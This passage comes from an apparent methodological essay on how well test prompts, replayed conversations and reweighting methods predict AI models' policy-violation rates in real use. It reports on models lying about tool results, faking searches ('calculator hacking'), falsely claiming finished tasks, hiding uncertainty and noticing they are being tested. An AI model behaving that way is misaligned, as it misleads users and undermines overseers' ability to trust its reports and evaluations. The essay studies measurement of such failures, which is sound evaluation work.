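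OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Few test builders find out whether better scores carry over to real use, but OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. It also added monitoring of whole sessions and trained the model to remember instructions for longer, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the tests.

The stated reason for using incidents is that a test should reflect the distribution and length of real sessions. Incidents preserve the length, the setting and the chain of events that led to a failure, which a generator might never produce. But they don't preserve the distribution, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. A set of incidents is therefore an extreme case of what Williams and colleagues call a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs.

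OpenAI now describes another set of tests, its Production Benchmarks, more carefully. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called the conversations in it "representative of production data". In the GPT-5.4 card, it called them representative of challenging examples from that data.

Aviation incident reports have the same limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, points out that NASA's voluntary system for reporting safety incidents can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen, or even to establish a stable trend. More reports may mean more incidents or more people reporting them. Similarly, if a test set grows with each new incident, a model's score may change because the set did. An auditor can avoid this by running old and new models on a fixed set.

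A past failure may not recur even when the situation that produced it is replayed. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its model had misbehaved to test whether new safeguards would catch the misbehavior. It cautions that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environments. A drop in failures on replayed incidents therefore overstates the improvement unless the auditor also reruns the old model.

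The set also depends on how people notice incidents. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a model to find unknown failures in real conversations from how users respond. This should work well for mistakes that annoy people, but it may work less well for the failures in EUDAIMONIA, because users who enjoy flattery or have come to depend on a chatbot have little reason to object.

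## How well do test prompts predict violation rates in actual use?

OpenAI forecast violation rates for its own new models by replaying real conversations with them, and most forecasts were within about a factor of two of the rates after release. Nobody appears to have published the same check for generated prompts. The strongest evidence for those is indirect. Petri's invented scenarios rank models in almost the same order as replayed real conversations do.

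### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after that message. The new model writes the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for each kind of violation, and the share of replies with that violation is the forecast rate. After release, GPT-5 Thinking grades a sample of the new model's replies to real users in the same way.

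The prompts come from recent conversations and are neither written for the test nor chosen for difficulty, so each kind of request keeps the frequency it had in recent use. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides their mistakes. If a grader missed half of all violations both times, the forecast could still look perfect.

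The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The researchers fixed only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. They registered these forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. The model was in use by then, but the team didn't look at the outcomes until April 21. They produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

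They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One predicts that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's challenging prompts, which cover nine of the 20 categories.

### Predicting the direction of change

In 13 cases, the rate for one of those nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

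The challenging prompts did worse than the simulation partly because of ties. Three of their six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the challenging prompts were right in seven of ten and the simulation in nine. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four of them and the challenging prompts in two.

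The simulation correctly predicted eight of the 14 smaller changes and the challenging prompts nine, so neither did much better than a coin toss. An auditor therefore has little reason to believe a small predicted rise.

### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts, three for each category, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some violations are always far more common than others, so almost any forecast that predicts more fabricated facts than extremism will score well on this measure. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, for example, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates don't change.

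The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in violations per 100,000 turns.

| Category | No change | Challenging prompts | Simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
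| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The simulation's best forecast was probably for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

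Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half or double the true rate has an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all its forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two of the true rate in 15 of the 20 categories, compared with 13 for forecasts that assumed no change.

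The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change on the preregistered test (p = 0.66), although the researchers had predicted that it would. The test scores each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of violations, so the same proportional error counts more for common violations than for rare ones. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Leaving out calculator hacking would not have put it ahead. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts hurt its average score even more than calculator hacking did, and offset its success on lying about tools.

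Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a method that assumes no change. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, since a developer most needs warning of large changes. But a method that assumes no change will inevitably do badly on categories picked because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

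The researchers had to convert scores on the challenging prompts into rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test scores and actual rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. With only three points per line, these forecasts can be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the actual rate. For harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, though, the converted scores were closer to the actual rates than the simulation's forecasts were.

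Overall, the simulation beat the converted scores in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). That p-value is weak evidence because, after seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the conversion, which made the challenging prompts look better. They say the final result is not confirmatory.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation. Let P_old be the mix of conversations with the previous model and P_new the mix after release. Let v_sim(x) be the new model's chance of a violation on conversation x in the simulation, and v_use(x) its chance in the real product. Then

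forecast − actual rate = Σ (P_old(x) − P_new(x)) v_sim(x) + Σ P_new(x) (v_sim(x) − v_use(x))

The first sum is the effect of a changed mix, as in the error formula for generated prompts. The second is the effect of an unrealistic simulation. To separate them, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations once the model was in use. Any remaining gap from the actual rate must come from the simulation or from chance, because the mix is the same.

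The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the problem was the software that ran the model in the simulation, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since changed the simulation's software. So for this group of users, the mix of requests changed little enough between models that old conversations remained a good guide. The researchers warn that this may not hold when a new model can do something earlier models couldn't.

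In the median category, violation rates also varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came between models. Some of the variation within a model's use may be due to OpenAI updating the instructions it gives the model. Even so, a violation rate in actual use describes a particular period, and any fixed set of prompts, real or generated, gradually goes out of date.

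OpenAI has since changed how it reports forecasts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulated rates, so that faults common to both runs would partly cancel. The replays with GPT-5.5 itself had a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only model for which OpenAI had reported checking forecasts it had fixed before seeing the outcomes.

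Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools, and an unreleased model can't safely be run on live systems. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on its employees' coding sessions, the realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5% when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

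Some evidence suggests that such simulations predict changes in misconduct. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and got 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suspicion of a test appeared in Astra's output in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the older models used in the original sessions, so a simulation based on real work can still look like a test. The gap between Astra and Sol was about the same when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's output showed suspicion. OpenAI treats the result as a sign of relative risk inside the company, not as a rate for outside customers.

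### The study tested no generated prompts

The challenging prompts in the 12-to-7 result are real prompts that earlier models had handled badly, so the result does not show that generated prompts forecast poorly. The study compares a random sample of real use with a sample selected by outcome, and shows that this selection makes forecasts considerably less accurate.

Williams and colleagues chose the challenging prompts as a strong baseline, reasoning that real prompts should predict violation rates at least as well as handwritten or synthetic ones. This is plausible when the generated prompts have also been selected for difficulty, since they then have the same selection bias as the challenging prompts and unnatural wording as well. It is less obvious when the generated prompts are meant to match ordinary use. Their wording and topics would still contain errors, but they would not be selected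 for difficulty, so they might predict better or worse than the challenging prompts.

### Replaying public conversations

An outside auditor can't replay OpenAI's private logs but can download WildChat. The same researchers took 100,000 WildChat conversations and replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

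Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates was 0.65. They describe the predictions as surprisingly accurate, which is fair given that the conversations were two to three years old. But 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate (1.04 orders of magnitude), so if the forecast was 10 violations per 100,000 turns, the actual rate could be anywhere from about one to 110.

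GPT-5.1 committed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in actual use, even though the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, long before the model existed. This suggests that old requests can be a good test for new failures, as long as people still make requests of that kind.

The predictions were much worse for behaviour connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for this group than for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are in this group. The mismatch may arise because a raw ratio can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero. A second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, also showed significantly larger errors for the agentic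 group.

This is probably because WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model meant to mislead. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is to be expected because that fault consists of hiding what the model thinks.

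WildChat is free and public, so an auditor who wants to estimate violation rates in ordinary chat has little reason to pay for a generated set that predicts them less well, even though WildChat is out of date. Based on these results, a generated set would need an average error below 2.44 to beat WildChat, and would have to identify the better of two models more than 63.9% of the time. A developer could test this cheaply by running the generated prompts on models already in use, applying the same graders and comparing the results with its logs.

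A set of prompts written to test rules would probably not predict violation rates in actual use without some correction, because its rates, like those on OpenAI's challenging prompts, could be many times too high. Generated prompts may predict better on agentic tasks, where WildChat is weak and an auditor can build the missing tools and files.

OpenAI doesn't expect its method of replaying conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for those risks. An auditor can write prompts that provoke such rare failures, but has no measured rate from replayed conversations to check the results against.

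### Petri and WildChat rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with generated scenarios, but only on how they rank models. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of rules. For the generated scenarios, they took Petri scores from a chart that Anthropic's Jan Leike had published in January 2026 and inferred the names of unlabelled models from their release dates.

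Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

This result is surprising because the two tests have little in common. WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri's scenarios are long and deal with deception, sabotage and other serious misconduct.

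Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the tests agree and don't choose between them. One is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as doing whatever the user asks, making things up or following instructions badly. In that case, both tests would measure the general quality of a model's conduct, and their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

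Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores improved over time, and if newer models are better at nearly everything, any two sensible tests will rank them similarly. A comparison among models released at about the same time would be more informative. The two halves of EUDAIMONIA, for example, agreed closely across all its models but hardly at all among models of similar quality.

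The choice of judge could also bias the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI model may be "marking its own homework" when it assesses other OpenAI models, and that Petri's ranking may therefore be fairer to competitors. When they repeated the WildChat assessment with o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed places. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share a bias towards the company's models. The close match with Petri is better evidence against a large bias, since the Petri scores came from Anthropic.

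Even perfect agreement on ranks would reveal almost nothing about rates. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it stays the same however much one stretches or squeezes the distances between them. Suppose three models have these violation rates:

| | Rate in use | Rate on generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Model H | 0.02% | 4% |
| Model J | 0.03% | 15% |
| Model K | 0.30% | 16% |

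The rank correlation between violation rates on the test and in actual use is exactly 1, but the test overstates the rate by a factor of 200 for H, 500 for J and 53 for K. J's rate on the test is almost as high as K's, although K breaks the rules ten times as often in use.

The comparison with Petri used WildChat as a stand-in for rates in actual use, and the researchers could check WildChat only against OpenAI's own traffic. In that check, WildChat results correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time within a single category, far below the 96% of pairs on which WildChat and Petri agreed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers closely related models and one kind of violation at a time, while the second pools all kinds of misconduct across several developers. The first is more relevant to an auditor checking a specific rule.

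An auditor who knows other models' violation rates can still use a reliable ranking to find the range in which a new model's rate should fall. If the new model ranks between one that breaks a rule 10 times per 100,000 turns and one that breaks it 40 times, its rate should lie between 10 and 40. This inference requires the ranking to hold in actual use for that particular rule, which the agreement between Petri and WildChat doesn't establish.

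## How can a rate from generated prompts be corrected?

Any correction needs some information about real use. An auditor who knows how common each kind of request is can reweight the results to match. With a sample of real requests, the auditor can set finer weights or measure the error directly. An auditor who has neither can still calculate the range of rates that plausible traffic would produce.

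### Reweighting by kind of request

Post-stratification is a standard tool in survey research, where pollsters who reach too many older people count each of them for less. An auditor can do the same by sorting the prompts into kinds and weighting each prompt by P_k/Q_k, the share of kind k in real use divided by its share in the generated set. The corrected rate is

R̂ = Σ P_k G_k

where G_k is the violation rate on generated prompts of kind k. In the opening example, the weights are 70%/10% = 7 for everyday requests, 25%/30% = 0.83 for sensitive ones and 5%/60% = 0.083 for borderline ones. They bring model A's rate from 13.3% back to 2.7%.

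The correction costs precision, because a few heavily weighted prompts now decide much of the result. A common measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

With these weights, 1,000 prompts carry the information of about 196. That figure is too low here because its calculation assumes that all prompts are equally uncertain, while the everyday ones seldom fail. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, the same as for about 460 real requests. But the set has only 100 everyday prompts, and each failure among them adds 0.7 points to the corrected rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 fails. The estimate would then be about 2.0%, and the usual formula would calculate the margin as if everyday requests never failed.

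*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this kind of correction. Every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the sample, and cases of the same kind must have the same distribution of outcomes in both. The second assumption is the doubtful one for generated prompts. If R_k is the violation rate on real requests of kind k, reweighting leaves an error of

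Σ P_k (G_k − R_k)

Suppose the generator's everyday prompts lead to violations 2% of the time, but real everyday prompts do so only 1% of the time. The corrected rate is then 3.4%, which is too high even though every weight is right.

The comparison of coding questions described earlier suggests that such differences are common. All the questions were for one kind of task, yet every model invented more packages when answering the generated ones. Churilov concludes that the rates on human-written questions are lower bounds on the rates in deployment. That follows only if real requests lead models to invent packages at least as often as Stack Overflow questions do, which the study didn't measure.

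Dividing the prompts into narrower kinds makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer prompts of each kind. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, notes that the method needs the population share of every combination of traits and enough respondents in each. Ten topics, three lengths and two tones make 60 combinations, so a set of 1,000 prompts would have an average of about 17 per combination.

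Prompts can also be grouped by difficulty instead of topic. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on benchmark questions rewritten in different styles. Rewriting failed more often at some levels of difficulty than at others, so the remaining questions could include too many easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers grouped the questions by the average score of all the models they tested and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. An auditor could undo the effect of a quality filter in the same way, though this would restore the mix of prompts before filtering, not the mix in real use.

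### Weights from a classifier

An auditor with a sample of real requests can avoid choosing kinds by giving each prompt its own weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). Multiplying by this weight turns an average over the generated set into an average over real use:

Σ Q(x) w(x) v(x) = Σ P(x) v(x) = R(P)

Nobody can look up P(x) or Q(x) for a piece of text, but a classifier trained to separate real requests from generated ones can estimate their ratio. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x is real, then

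w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × (number of generated prompts / number of real requests)

If a classifier is trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated prompts, a generated prompt with a 20% estimated chance of being real gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses a related method to predict a model's score on a new set of coding prompts by reweighting existing ones. It models the prompt distributions with a neural network instead of training a classifier.

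No weight can restore a request that the generator never writes, so the error from missing kinds of request remains.

The weights also become unreliable when the two sets are easy to tell apart. A classifier can sort almost every prompt correctly and still get the ratio badly wrong. Suppose a prompt is 99% likely to be real and the classifier puts it at 99.9%. The classification is correct either way, but with samples of equal size the weight becomes 999 instead of 99. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In a simple simulation, the estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples, and each further fixed reduction in error required multiplying the sample size. To address this, they build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. *Distributional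 Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) warns of severe bias when the sets overlap poorly or differ in size, so an auditor with 1,000 real requests might do better to train the classifier on those and only 1,000 generated ones.

Even correct weights can leave an effective sample much smaller than the number of prompts. If a classifier is right with probability a, and a is at least 75%, the effective sample is at most 2(1 − a) times the number of prompts. The classifiers that Mehri and colleagues trained on simulated users were right between 90.9% and 99.6% of the time. At those two accuracies, 1,000 prompts would give effective samples of at most 182 and 8, respectively. The auditor can make the weights less uneven by showing the classifier only traits that seem likely to affect violations, such as topic and directness. The result then depends on the same assumption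 as post-stratification, that prompts with the same traits are equally likely to draw a violation.

### A small real sample as an anchor

A few hundred real requests also allow an auditor to measure the error directly. The generator writes a counterpart to each real request, the audited model answers both, and the same judge assesses all the answers. The auditor then adds the difference between the two rates to the rate on a much larger generated set:

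R̂ = G_N + (Y_n − G_n)

Here Y_n is the violation rate on the n real requests, G_n the rate on their generated counterparts, and G_N the rate on the large set of N generated prompts. If the rates in 500 pairs are 3.0% on real requests and 5.0% on generated ones, and the rate on the large set is 5.4%, the corrected rate is 5.4% + (3.0% − 5.0%) = 3.4%.

This estimate is unbiased if the real requests are a random sample of the target population and the generator produces the counterparts and the large set in the same way. G_N and G_n then have the same expected value, so they cancel on average, however unrealistic the prompts are. If the auditor filtered only the large set for difficulty, and this raised that set's expected rate by three points, the corrected rate would be three points too high on average.

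The large set also needs to be based on new requests. If the generator wrote 20 more counterparts to each of the same 500 requests, the set would grow to 10,000 without containing anything new about what users ask, and the correction would only add noise. But an auditor who had 10,000 real messages could send those to the model instead, so the method makes most sense when the auditor can't see all the messages in full. A developer might release one-line summaries of 10,500 randomly chosen requests and the full text of only 500. The generator could then write one prompt from each summary.

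The uncertainty comes from both sets:

SE² = s²(Y − G)/n + s²(G)/N

The first term, which is the variance of the difference within pairs divided by the number of pairs, is usually the largest. It depends on the overlap, meaning how often the model breaks the rule on both members of a pair. In the example, the model breaks the rule on 15 of the 500 real requests and 25 of their counterparts. The table gives the 95% margin of error for three amounts of overlap, with a large set of 10,000 prompts.

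| Pairs in which both draw a violation | 500 real requests alone | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 15 | 1.5 points | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |

Unless the pairs agree very closely, the plain correction is less precise than ignoring the generated prompts and using the 500 real requests alone.

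The formula is the one in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for scientists with a few real measurements and many machine predictions. The method averages the predictions over the large dataset and subtracts their average error on the measured cases. The paper notes that, for estimating averages, this is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. In an audit, the verdict on a generated counterpart serves as the prediction.

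The tuned correction in the last column comes from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*. It gives the generated prompts only as much influence as they have earned:

R̂ = Y_n + λ (G_N − G_n), with λ = Cov(Y, G) / ((1 + n/N) Var(G))

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the generated prompts. In a test on satellite data about Amazon deforestation, when most of the 1,596 cases had real measurements, the plain correction did worse than using those measurements alone, while the tuned correction did better than both.

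With ten overlapping pairs, λ is about 0.35 and the corrected rate is 3.1%. The margin of 1.3 points is about what 650 real requests would give, so the 10,000 generated prompts add as much information as 150 real ones. Generating them may still be worthwhile if real requests are very hard to get.

Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, use pairs in much the same way for social science. They generate each synthetic text from one real text, so the results on the two are correlated, and their estimator uses that correlation. If the synthetic data are uninformative, the estimate is only as precise as one from the real data alone, at least in large samples. They warn against simply pooling the real and synthetic data. In the example, pooling would give a rate of 5.3%, almost the same as the rate on the generated prompts alone.

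Researchers who evaluate language models use prediction-powered inference more often to correct for the judge's errors than for the mixture of prompts. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines many automatic ratings with a few human ones. An auditor who applied this method to generated prompts would get a better estimate of R(Q), the rate on the generated mixture, but would learn nothing about R(P).

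Their main idea is still useful for correcting prompts. They calculate a separate correction for each kind of input and combine the results, weighting them by each kind's known share. For averages in large samples, this is at least as precise as *PPI++*. An auditor who knows the real shares could pair real and generated requests within each kind, which removes the error that post-stratification leaves. Only about 25 of 500 pairs drawn in real proportions would be borderline, but the auditor could collect extra borderline pairs because the weights correct for the oversampling.

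### Oversampling risky requests

An anchor of 500 requests is far too small for a rule that a model breaks a few times in 100,000 turns. Someone with access to real traffic can instead sample risky requests more heavily, then weight the results to correct for it. The weights are known exactly because the sampler sets the chance of drawing each request, so no classifier is needed to estimate them.

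Suppose 1% of requests are risky and lead to a violation 5% of the time, while the rest do so 0.01% of the time. The overall violation rate is about 0.06%. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about six violations and give a margin of error of 0.048 percentage points, almost as large as the rate. Sampling about 1,800 risky and 8,200 ordinary requests instead halves the margin to 0.024 points. A random sample would need about 41,000 requests to achieve that. Sampling 5,000 of each would find more violations but give a slightly larger margin, 0.028 points. With that split, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary requests, which are so numerous that even a tiny violation rate among them affects the overall rate.

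Pinterest measures harmful content on its platform this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks a policy. Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score from a separate model. A small constant added to the score ensures that even the items that look safest can be selected. A language model then labels the sampled items, and each item's weight is inversely proportional to its chance of selection. The score isn't used to decide whether an item breaks a policy, so a poor score mainly widens the interval instead of biasing the rate.

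As the opening section explained, a judge's false alarms can swamp rare violations. If TPR is the share of violations that the judge catches and FPR the share of innocent responses that it flags, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When violations are rare, the accuracy of this correction depends heavily on the estimate of the FPR. In the opening section's example, the true rate was 0.1% and the FPR was 1%. An auditor who estimated the FPR at 0.9% would get a corrected rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate. Dobi and colleagues recommend checking the judge on items drawn by the same weighted method, since the judge may make more mistakes on risky content. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) similarly checks its judges on a quota of responses from each group of verdicts, then weights the results to restore the real proportions.

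The reduction in runs can be much larger when failures cluster on a few inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, draws those more often and reweights the results. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. They also limit the weights by drawing some variants from the original distribution. If a tenth of the draws come from that distribution, no weight can exceed ten.

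Kim and colleagues could calculate exact weights because they defined their population as all variants of a problem in equal proportions. An auditor's target population is real use, so the auditor has to get the frequencies from data. Williams and colleagues suggest adding such oversampling to deployment simulation to find failures too rare to show up in an ordinary sample.

A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often this happens by drawing answers from a second model and weighting each by how much more or less likely the audited model is than the second model to write it. Those likelihoods are often unavailable for commercial models, and the second model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the audited model could.

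### Bounding the rate without traffic data

An outside auditor who doesn't know the real mix of requests can calculate the rate under several plausible mixes. Suppose the auditor believes that between 10% and 40% of requests are sensitive and between 1% and 10% are borderline. Both models' rates rise with either share, so the auditor can find the range for each model by calculating its rate with both shares at their lowest and again with both at their highest.

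| Everyday / sensitive / borderline | Model A violates | Model B violates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% / 10% / 1% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.9 points |
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 1.4 points |
| 50% / 40% / 10% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 0.8 points |

Model A's rate lies between 1.5% and 4.1%, compared with 1% to 20% if the auditor assumed nothing about the mix. The two models' ranges overlap, but A has the lower rate under every mix the auditor allows. The gap between two models can therefore be much less uncertain than either rate, so an auditor who wants to rank them should bound the gap directly.

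Some rankings stay the same when the mix of questions changes. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored models on the academic test MMLU under three mixes fixed in advance. One weighted all subjects equally, one weighted them by number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed but the ranking didn't, and the leader stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points ahead of the runner-up. But these mixes differ much less from one another than a rule-testing set may differ from real use.

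The bounds should also allow for sampling error and for generated prompts that are easier or harder than real ones of the same kind. If the real rate within each kind could be anywhere from half to twice the generated rate, model A's range widens to between 0.7% and 8.2%. Choosing that factor of two takes judgement unless the auditor has earlier comparisons of real and generated rates.

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, correct a synthetic interval using past tasks that have both real and synthetic data. They measure the gap between the two on each past task, then widen the new interval by a gap that few of those tasks exceeded. If generated prompts give an interval of 4% to 6% and the largest gap in 19 past audits was three percentage points, the new interval is 1% to 9%. If the original interval has 95% confidence and there is a 95%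 chance that the new gap is no larger than the largest past gap, the widened interval contains the real rate at least 90% of the time. With fewer than 19 past audits, no finite widening could guarantee a 95% chance of covering the new gap.

The guarantee assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that the new task is no more likely than any past one to have an unusually large gap. Tan and Zrnic tested the method on simulated answers to American opinion surveys, using 33 tasks from an earlier survey wave. The ordinary intervals were often too narrow to contain the true average, while the widened ones contained it about as often as intended. Audits may fit the assumption less well, because an auditor often picks a rule or a model because something about it seems new. The gaps may also be too large for the interval to be useful, as they were between GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's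 challenging prompts and its failure rates in use.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can make or check most of these corrections only if the auditor publishes more than the overall rate.

| Item | What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Model, version, settings and full instructions | See whether it is related to an audited model and how hard it tried to provoke violations |
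| Seeds | Source, method of selection and number of prompts from each | Look for missing kinds of request and allow for clustering |
| Filters | Every rule and cut-off, and any model whose answers affected selection | Identify models that the selection put at a disadvantage |
| Discarded prompts | Number removed at each step, and the violation rate on a random sample of them | Estimate the rate before filtering |
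| Weights | Share assigned to each kind, its source and the effective sample size | Replace the shares with better ones |
| Rates by kind | Number of prompts and violations for each kind | Calculate the rate for a different population |

Auditors rarely publish results on the prompts they discard, but testing even a small sample of them can help correct the rate. In the earlier example of selection by outcome, the auditor kept the 20 prompts on which model C did worst, and model D broke the rule on 33% of them. Model D would have broken it on only 5% of the 180 discarded prompts. Weighting the two figures by the shares of prompts kept and discarded, 10% and 90%, gives model D's rate of 7.8% on the full set. The auditor would still have to correct this rate for the difference between generated prompts and real use.

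Each prompt should also carry a record of how it entered the set. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, samples some user messages in proportion to real traffic and includes others because they seemed to require memory of earlier messages. It labels every message with its group and keeps that label even when a later check shows that the initial guess about memory was wrong. It calculates rates for real traffic only from the proportional group, because a rate over both groups combined would describe neither real traffic nor the selected messages.
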